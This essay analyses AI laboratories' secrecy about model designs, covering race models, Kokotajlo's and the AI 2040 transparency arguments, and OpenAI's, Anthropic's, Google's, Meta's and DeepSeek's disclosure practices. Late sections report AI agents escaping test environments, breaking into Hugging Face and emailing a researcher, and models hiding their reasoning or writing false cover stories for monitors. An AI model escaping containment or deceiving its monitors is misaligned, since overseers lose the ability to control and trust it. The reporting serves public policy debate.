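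Nobody knows m for AI. Companies a few months behind the leader still find customers, which suggests a low value. If the first laboratory to automate its own research could gain a permanent lead, the value would be high. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near their end. They point out that physicists kept publishing on fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but became secretive as success grew more certain. But the war was also spreading, which may help explain the secrecy.

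Their historical cases also include Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible account of Soviet strength might have prevented the build-up. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off an arms race.

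They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it. The missile race was also partly a race to build more of a known weapon. Khrushchev's boast is still a useful warning about hints. A rival that hears of a breakthrough but cannot check it may imagine a much bigger lead than exists. A laboratory that gives a vague hint may therefore frighten its competitors more than one that publishes a modest result in full.

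A bigger lead is not always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a country behind in a risky technology will not use it before catching up if the country is weak or its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. Keeping such a rival behind would reduce the danger. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of related work by Stafford, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

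Secrecy can also hinder an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because each firm may suspect the other of pressing ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem by letting rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. An agreement to slow down depends on what each firm's models can do and how fast they are improving, so firms might be able to reassure each other without sharing designs.

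### Time to pause

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom expected openness to have mostly good short-term effects. Shared code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so openness lets more people use existing techniques. Companies might invest less in research if they could not keep the profits, but an inventor still has a head start while others learn to use the idea.

His long-term worry was that a developer might not have enough of a lead to add safety measures. A safety mechanism might take six months to design and test after the rest of a system is finished, or make the system a hundred times slower. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept either, but one with rivals close behind would lose first place by doing so.

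By the estimates in the previous section, few secrets would give a laboratory enough time for such a pause. A design with a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency gives a lead of one to four months, shorter than Bostrom's six. A tenfold gain gives seven months or more, if the secret doesn't leak and rivals don't catch up by using more chips. The argument from slack therefore applies to rare, very large advances, or to a laboratory with several smaller secrets whose gains add up.

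Bostrom also saw safety benefits in openness. Developers get constant feedback on how capable their system is but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside experts, who may have less to gain from speed, could correct that bias. Openness would also make it harder for one small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success, which the race model represents as lower enmity (e), have less reason to rush.

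He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good and openness about capabilities a mixed case. He suggested that a project might publish its science and code early on, when the information would spread anyway, and stop publishing later. But a company that can stop whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share. On his view, the case for keeping an architecture secret grows stronger as AI approaches the level at which people could lose control of it.

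### Who can use a published design

Publishing a dangerous idea can help both people who want to prevent harm and people who might cause it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when it helps the defenders more. Publishing a software flaw often does, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own.

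In other fields, disclosure does less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Knowing how to build an atomic bomb does little to help anyone build a shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles these cases. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploit people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which a software update cannot fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

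The main worry with a new architecture is a careless developer, rather than a criminal as with voice imitation. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their approach also applies to accidents, where the remedy may be to repair the technology itself. Suppose Harrow's design made its model's reasoning harder to read. Outside researchers who knew the design could look for a new way to monitor the model's reasoning. Their method would be easier to spread than a defence in the telephone case because only a few frontier laboratories would have to adopt it, though a careless laboratory might not bother.

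According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Few companies could turn a vague remark about architecture into a working model, and the strongest of them might find the idea anyway. Safety researchers would often get even less from the remark, because they need a model to test or a fairly exact description of it. A hint can alert these researchers to a problem, but it may give a competitor a research plan while the researchers still have nothing to study. This argument against hints does not apply to fuller disclosure.

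Shevlane and Dafoe recommend asking what rule on publication the whole field should follow. They reject the defence, which scientists sometimes give, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. One engineer's remark may save rivals only a week, but they would save much more time if every laboratory allowed such remarks.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, while they used it to automate their research and build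 more powerful systems.

In that case a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo worried most about faults that lead a system to prevent people from noticing and correcting them, because a single one could be catastrophic. He argued that even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted, they would have unprecedented power and strong temptations to abuse it.

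He had once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out through espionage. He noted that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wanted companies to report the test scores of their best internal models and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models. He also wanted companies to publish a safety case, a documented argument that their systems are safe enough, and to let employees criticise it. None of this directly requires a company to publish its architecture. But if a safety case relies on reading the model's chain of thought, critics need to know how much the model can compute without writing anything down. The argument is therefore strongest against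 hiding capabilities, and applies to hiding designs mainly where safety depends on the design.

In an online discussion of the post, one reader objected that these measures would greatly help competitors by pointing to the right research direction, helping them attract investment and making distillation easier. The reader also doubted that American companies spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The history of reasoning models supports the point about research direction. Moonshot AI was already competing hard in 2024, yet by one researcher's account it gave long chains of thought low priority until o1 appeared. Even if rivals cannot race any harder, as Kokotajlo claims, they may be working on the wrong idea, and disclosure could show them a better one.

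Another participant replied that a disclosure rule for all companies should be judged differently from a disclosure by one company. The case for such a rule would depend on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, and whether this outweighs the value of informing people outside the industry. The participant argued that investors and insiders mostly know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss rumours as hype.

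The first reader agreed that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but worried that the companies that guard their secrets well may also be the more careful ones. A disclosure rule would then pass their knowledge to more reckless competitors. Neither participant had data on this.

### Total research transparency

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, went further with *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The scenario depends on an agreement between the United States and China.

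A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends making nearly all AI research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights and some training data would stay inside guarded data centres, where all outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second. Even with the whole connection, a thief would need almost 12 days to extract a trillion weights stored at one byte each, but only a moment to send out a description of the architecture.

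The plan compares this with two more secretive arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, who may come and go; the public gets edited reports | about 47% |
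| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | about 14% |

If these guesses are even roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than it seems to, because almost half of the progress leaks even from a guarded site. The plan's proponents accept that full transparency would help covert projects, but they think badly informed regulation is a greater danger.

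They also argue that secrecy encourages companies to develop dangerous designs. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company has a reason to explore designs that reason in internal numbers, because a rival might do so first. If every design became public immediately, such a design would give no company a lasting advantage, and each company could see that the others were not pursuing it. Bostrom had listed weaker incentives for research as a possible drawback of openness, but here weakening them is part of the purpose.

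This argument works only if everyone has to disclose. If Harrow alone published its design, its rivals could use it and continue developing unreadable models in private. The proposal therefore gives governments a reason to consider a common rule, but it gives a single laboratory little guidance on whether to hint at an advance today. Its supporters admit that companies might avoid studying their own models' misbehaviour if they had to publish the results, and that leading companies and parts of the US government would probably oppose the proposal. One critic added that the policy is hard to reverse, because nobody can take back a published algorithm.

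A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supported the plan in the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on risks at several companies, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions. It could ask about specific known concerns but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anybody knew of an unlocked door. The writer conceded that total transparency would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China, and expected to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

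### How a leader spends its months

Laboratories have several reasons to keep advances secret. Kokotajlo expected the leaders of an AGI project to fear public backlash and faster competitors, and perhaps to worry privately that someone would shut the project down. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he said that AI projects hoard their secrets for competitive reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

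All these motives would lead a laboratory to keep its design secret, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the secrecy alone. Suppose they think Harrow is equally likely to be protecting its sales or protecting time for safety work, and that it would keep its design secret 90% of the time in either case. Once they see that it has done so, the odds are still even. To learn more, they need to look at decisions where the two motives would lead Harrow to make different choices.

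| Decision | If Harrow mainly protects its sales | If Harrow mainly protects time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the design to the public | Says little | Says little |
| Describing it to investors and job candidates | Hints where this helps to raise money or hire | Says as little as it does in public |
| Showing it to trusted safety researchers | Avoids the risk of a leak | Accepts some risk in return for criticism |
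| Releasing a finished model | Releases it as soon as it will sell | Waits for test results, even at a cost |
| Starting on a more capable model | Starts at once | Waits until it understands the present one |
| Sharing safety methods | Keeps those that give it an advantage | Publishes them |

No single row is conclusive, because a company may hold back a model when it has too few chips to serve customers, or publish safety research to improve its reputation. A company that cares only about money might also test thoroughly for fear of lawsuits. Motives can be mixed as well. How Harrow uses its lead matters more for everyone else's safety than why it wanted one.

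The public evidence about real laboratories is thin and mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that a leading company can stop some of its work, at least after a serious incident, but not that a secret lead made the pause possible or that OpenAI would have continued if its rivals had been closer.

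The same article described AI executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. If they are right, today's secrets have not given them the slack Bostrom had in mind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that both his company and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The companies might have been even more reckless with shorter leads, but nobody has tested this.

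Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but wanting to keep a design from rivals does not justify opposing audits in general, because an auditor could check how a laboratory uses its lead without telling competitors anything about the design.

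Harrow could make its case easier to check. If it expected a four-month lead, it could promise to spend three of those months on testing and not to start a larger training run until the tests were done. A year later it could publish the dates on which it finished the model, ended the tests and began training the next one. These dates would show whether Harrow had kept its promise, and by then they would be of little use to a rival.

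## What laboratories have said and withheld about their designs

Outsiders can rarely check how a laboratory uses a lead, but they can compare its statements about publishing with its publications. Few laboratories have a detailed public rule about what to disclose. Most have a sentence or two in a founding document and some remarks by executives, and they routinely leave the same facts out of their technical reports. Two smaller organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the start-up Conjecture, wrote fuller secrecy policies, which show what a serious attempt to avoid hints involves.

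### OpenAI's reasons for publishing less

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open within weeks of its launch. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its legal dispute with Musk.

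OpenAI gave the public a different reason in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter does not give competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI even promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first and to help it instead, which would presumably mean sharing some designs.

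When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected that to change as models became more powerful. Insiders seldom rank the two motives in public, and his answer is credible because putting safety first would have been more flattering. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in earlier years.

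Sutskever's safety argument was that a powerful enough model would make it easy for someone to cause great harm. That is a good reason to guard a model's weights but a weaker one to hide its number of layers, since a person who wants to misuse a model needs a trained one.

OpenAI does publish designs when it has less to lose. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and disclosed that the model had 36 layers, each with 128 experts, of which four are active for any token. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 without giving its size or layout.

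The Charter may no longer be a good guide to OpenAI's policy. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* describes a new set of principles from 2026, in which the company says it can imagine having to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI takes this to mean that OpenAI may restrict access to its models, but a rule about access would give researchers little guidance on what they may say about how the models work.

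### Publishing the pretraining scores

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI disclosed how well its models since GPT-3.5 predicted text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, presented the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Laboratories typically treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

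The measure is log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. OpenAI takes the probability p that the model gave to each correct next token in a test text and averages −log p over the text. With natural logarithms, a model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would score (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04.

On OpenAI's own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these figures also use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI.

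He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. A leading laboratory has therefore publicly favored disclosure, at least for a measure of progress.

The figures may help rivals more than an ordinary test score would. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a competitor can infer that pretraining is worth more effort again. This narrows its search, much as the interview with Harrow's chief scientist did.

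But the competitor cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new designs, because Pachocki credits long-term investment in research and computing power. It also can't compare its scores directly with OpenAI's, since it has no access to OpenAI's code and may divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection to comparing laboratories, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This makes the figures less useful to a rival and for setting a common limit.

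### Anthropic's rule on capabilities research

Anthropic's written rule goes further than OpenAI's because it covers demonstrations as well as papers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas:

- Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general, and includes anything that makes language models more efficient.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
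- Alignment science tests whether those methods work.

Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Most new architectures would count as capabilities research. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", so the policy also covers step 2 of the disclosure scale.

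Safety research overlaps with research that makes models more valuable. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, and argues that safety methods with practical uses encourage developers to invest in safety. Because these methods also make models more valuable, publishing them can help competitors.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos as a model too dangerous for general release and gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that the system card described the model escaping its test environment and emailing a researcher. Apart from partners such as Google, rivals could not use Mythos, but all of them now knew that a model with its abilities could be built.

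Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the delay in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted. Anthropic had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" so that others could secure their systems. This is some evidence for the third premise of the argument for withholding, that a leader can use its lead well. But Amodei was defending his own record, and Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic's choices in several of the cases Amodei lists.

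Anthropic also describes some models that it does not plan to sell. In August 2026, it disclosed that staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called the model a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and did not describe the model's design.

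Anthropic's system cards follow the same pattern. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers the model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the broad types of training data, but not how many parameters it has or how its layers are arranged. Amodei cites such long reports as proof of the company's efforts to inform the public about risks. They are good evidence of openness about what a model does, but they don't disclose how much it can compute between one written token and the next.

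Critics think Anthropic has changed its conduct more than its publishing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post which claims that the company's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The post criticises Anthropic for later releasing Claude 3 Opus and other models that the company described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Amodei now argues that his strategy of raising standards across the industry works far better for a company at the frontier. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has a reason to keep its designs secret, whatever it thinks about the speed of AI progress.

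### What Anthropic told its investors

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to explain its commercial risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic warned that hackers could obtain information about its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The hackers might work for a foreign state or already be employees. A spy could apply for a job under a false name, and outsiders could put pressure on existing staff. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were worried about the same routes through staff.

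The filing also shows why even a short-lived secret is valuable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A secret design that delays rivals by four months would keep them behind for much of the time in which a model earns most of its money. That lead could be worth billions in sales, even if it is too short for much safety work.

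Customers may be leaving older models for Anthropic's own newer ones, so the revenue figure does not prove that competitors make older models worthless. Yeni Şafak also reports that Anthropic told investors that differences between advanced models may narrow, and that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. A company with those worries has a strong commercial reason to keep ordinary improvements secret, even without a safety argument.

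### Google DeepMind's delays and Meta's retreat

Google published the transformer architecture in 2017 and has grown more cautious about publishing since its competitors profited from it. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 its research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had added a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and required researchers to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

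The newspaper's sources, seven current and former scientists, described commercial motives. Some also said Google DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad compared with OpenAI's. If so, a rule that protects technical secrets can also suppress criticism. The company replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

A six-month embargo would protect most designs for as long as they give a lead. By the earlier estimates, a design that improves efficiency 1.4-fold gives a lead of one to four months, so the company loses little by publishing it after six. The embargo would often be too short for a tenfold gain, so the company would have to make exceptions for its most important designs.

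Google has continued to publish designs since then, but mostly not for its best models. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says that the models are sparse mixtures of experts (step 4) but omits their size and number of experts. For Gemma 3, a smaller model with public weights, Google disclosed that every five layers with an attention span of 1,024 tokens are followed by one that can attend to the whole text. Google researchers also described Titans, a design with a memory that the network updates as it reads, and in November 2025 a related approach called Nested Learning. Outsiders cannot tell whether any commercial Gemini model uses these ideas.

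Meta was more open and has changed more. Its 2024 report on Llama 3.1 gave the largest model's layer count (126), its parameter count (405 billion) and many details of training. Mark Zuckerberg argued then that Meta could afford to share because its business did not depend on selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without making the weights public.

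Zuckerberg's later reason may be sincere, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta had spent heavily on hiring a new research team whose ideas it had reason to protect. As with GPT-4, either motive would explain the decision.

### Laboratories that still publish

Several Chinese developers publish their designs in the detail that was normal in the United States before 2023. DeepSeek's report on V3, the base model for R1, gives the number of layers (61), the number of specialised experts in each mixture-of-experts layer (256) and the number of those experts that process each token (eight). It also explains how the model compresses the keys and values used in attention, and puts the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours. The report and weights together are close to step 6, although DeepSeek did not release the training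 data.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained this policy in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a fast-changing technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that its real protection is a team that keeps learning. He also said that a company loses little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. Bostrom had described almost the same incentive in 2017.

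Liang's reasons suit a company that is catching up, because it gains users and recruits from openness and has fewer unique secrets to lose. Chinese companies also make exceptions to openness. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but kept those of its large Qwen3-Max private in 2025.

These publications reduce the advantage an American laboratory gains by keeping its architecture secret. A rival can start from the best public design, so a secret one helps only to the extent that it is better. If Harrow's design is ten times as efficient as its previous model but only twice as efficient as DeepSeek's, secrecy gives Harrow only a twofold advantage in efficiency over a rival that uses DeepSeek's published design.

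Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product and had not described its method. The Wall Street Journal reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before entering the office. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", which implies that the company is not repeating OpenAI's approach but does not reveal what it is doing instead.

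### The policies of MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that most new results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Anyone who wanted to publish therefore had to justify doing so, whereas Anthropic's later rule depends on the type of research.

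Soares worried that a better theoretical understanding of AI might help people build more capable systems. He also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. Keeping ideas private by default spares them that question at the start of a project, when nobody yet knows how an idea could be used.

Secrecy also hinders work inside the organisation. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who left before the policy appeared, wrote in 2021 that managers had told staff not to ask each other about their projects, because anyone with a secret project would then have had to reveal that it existed. Researchers instead discussed their work with an executive, who could introduce people working on similar problems. The rule applies to colleagues the same principle a press office follows when it declines to comment on any rumour, but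 it makes useful chance conversations much less likely.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it. Because the results are unpublished, outsiders can't judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure, whether the results were dangerous, or whether keeping them secret was worthwhile.

In July 2022, Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published its internal policy for handling information that could speed up AI capabilities. The company classed projects as public, private or secret. Anyone could know about public projects, all staff and selected outsiders could know about private ones, and only named individuals could know about secret ones. For private and secret projects, staff kept a document recording what was restricted and who knew it.

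A list of names makes a leak easier to trace and helps new employees work out whom to talk to. The middle level also lets trusted outsiders criticise work that the public cannot see. Most of the larger laboratories' published statements don't mention this option. But if the list leaks, it is a hint, since a competitor could learn which specialists are working together.

| Organisation | Written rule or public statement | Practice | Stated or reported reason |
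|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Expected in 2018 to publish less | Withholds the designs of its main models; published those of gpt-oss and its pretraining scores | Safety and security in 2018; mainly competition in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Generally no capabilities research; care with demonstrations | Withholds designs; describes abilities and risks at length | Not speeding up AI capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | A reported six-month delay for strategic papers | Names Gemini's general design; gives details for smaller open models | Competition, according to staff |
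| Meta | Care about what it releases | Full details for Llama 3.1; no public weights for Muse Spark | New safety concerns |
| Safe Superintelligence | No detailed policy | Has kept its method secret | Little explanation |
| DeepSeek | Founder's defence of openness | Publishes designs, methods and weights | Recruitment and reputation |
| MIRI | Internal by default from 2018 | Released selected results | Safety, and freedom to think |
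| Conjecture | Three levels of access from 2022 | Restricted some projects to named people | Not speeding up AI capabilities |

### Altman's remark and the mathematics olympiad

Executives and researchers often say more in conversation than their employers put in technical reports. On 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Sam Altman told a business summit in San Francisco that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room to see researchers "push the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward".

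Altman did not name an ability, so the remark falls short even of step 2. A competitor could not have used it to add an idea to its list, cross one off, or work out what to reproduce. The press reports on Q* a week later were much more informative because they mentioned school mathematics. Investors and job applicants, however, could gather from Altman's remark that OpenAI was still making discoveries, and the remark is best understood as publicity.

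OpenAI revealed more on 19 July 2025, when its researcher Alexander Wei announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. He credited "breaking new ground in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Test-time compute scaling means giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. His colleague Noam Brown added that new techniques had made models "a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks".

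This is a clear case of step 3. Earlier reasoning models had learned mainly from problems whose answers a program could check. A proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to mark, so many researchers doubted that the same approach would work for proofs. Wei and Brown told them that a solution existed, that it was general, and that it involved reinforcement learning rather than a special language for formal proofs, but kept the method secret.

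Google DeepMind, which needed no such help, announced two days later that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the same score and that the olympiad's coordinators had officially marked its answers. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Google had waited because the organisers asked companies to let independent experts verify the results first. OpenAI's haste suggests that it cared about attention, and Google's result suggests that OpenAI's lead was at most a few days.

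The announcement may have helped rivals that were further behind. On 27 November 2025, 131 days after Wei's post, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek published the weights and the method. It trained one model to mark proofs and used the marks to train another to write proofs, rewarding the second model for finding faults in its own work. Wei and Brown had described a result that DeepSeek could aim for and a general way to get there. But DeepSeek had also published earlier research on mathematical proofs and could learn from Google's announcement, so nobody can say how much time Wei and Brown saved it.

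### Sutskever on ideas he would not discuss

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever discussed why people learn from far fewer examples than AI models do. Patel asked how researchers might give models the same ability. Sutskever said he had many opinions on this, but "we live in a world where not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and this was one of those ideas. He thought it could be done, and said that people's ability to learn this way was proof.

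Sutskever's answer reveals his area of interest, as step 3 does, but not any success in it. He did not claim to have a working model, and every competitor already knew that people learn efficiently. In the search model, his answer slightly shortens the list of things that Safe Superintelligence may be trying but doesn't change the chance of success. His open refusal to discuss the subject also attracts attention and may make a rival care more about it.

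In the same interview he said that he now saw more value in showing powerful AI to the public, because people find it hard to imagine. A laboratory can show what a system does and still hide how it works. But judging by o1, a demonstration is often enough to persuade a competitor to start similar work.

An earlier remark by Sutskever shows that a hint can also mislead. He told Reuters in 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*. OpenAI's own scores later confirmed that its pretraining changed little until late 2025, then improved greatly in 2026. A competitor that abandoned pretraining because of the remark would have been right for about a year, but badly placed once pretraining improved.

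In the spring of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology that a coming model code-named Spud was "a new pre-train", and spoke of the "big model smell" that people notice in larger systems. This is again step 3, because he attributed the gain to a new and very large base model. Most of his other comments, such as that Spud would solve "much harder problems", were the kind of general claim found in advertising. The useful part was brief, and only a company with enough chips to train a very large model could act on it.

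### The employees who spoke to Axios

The largest group of insiders to describe unreleased models did so anonymously, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that the companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some insiders thought that companies should stop training new models altogether.

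According to the sources, the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Almost all of this is step 2. The article names reinforcement learning as one cause of the rapid progress, but every competitor has known that since o1. It does not describe an architecture or training change that would explain why the models show less of their reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called a similar decline in visible reasoning in its model Astra unintentional. Rivals also had better evidence of the models' power, since Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis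 that an unreleased version of Claude helped to produce, and OpenAI had shown proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

The disclosures were much more useful to politicians than to competitors, since politicians could respond without knowing architectural details such as how many layers the models had. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Representative Greg Casar urged Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories and said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz found it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

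The November warnings were probably not planned as publicity, because the employees complained that their own executives were out of touch with the risks and might choose profit over safety. Anthropic's shares also fell below their initial price in early trading that day, although nothing shows that the article was the cause. Big Technology had asked in April whether "most dangerous" had become a way to say "most powerful", or a cover for a shortage of computing power. That suspicion fits some earlier leaks better. According to NDTV, senior AI developers and government officials told Axios' chief executive in March 2026 that coming models were "scary good" at breaking into complex systems, a phrase that could also be used to sell them.

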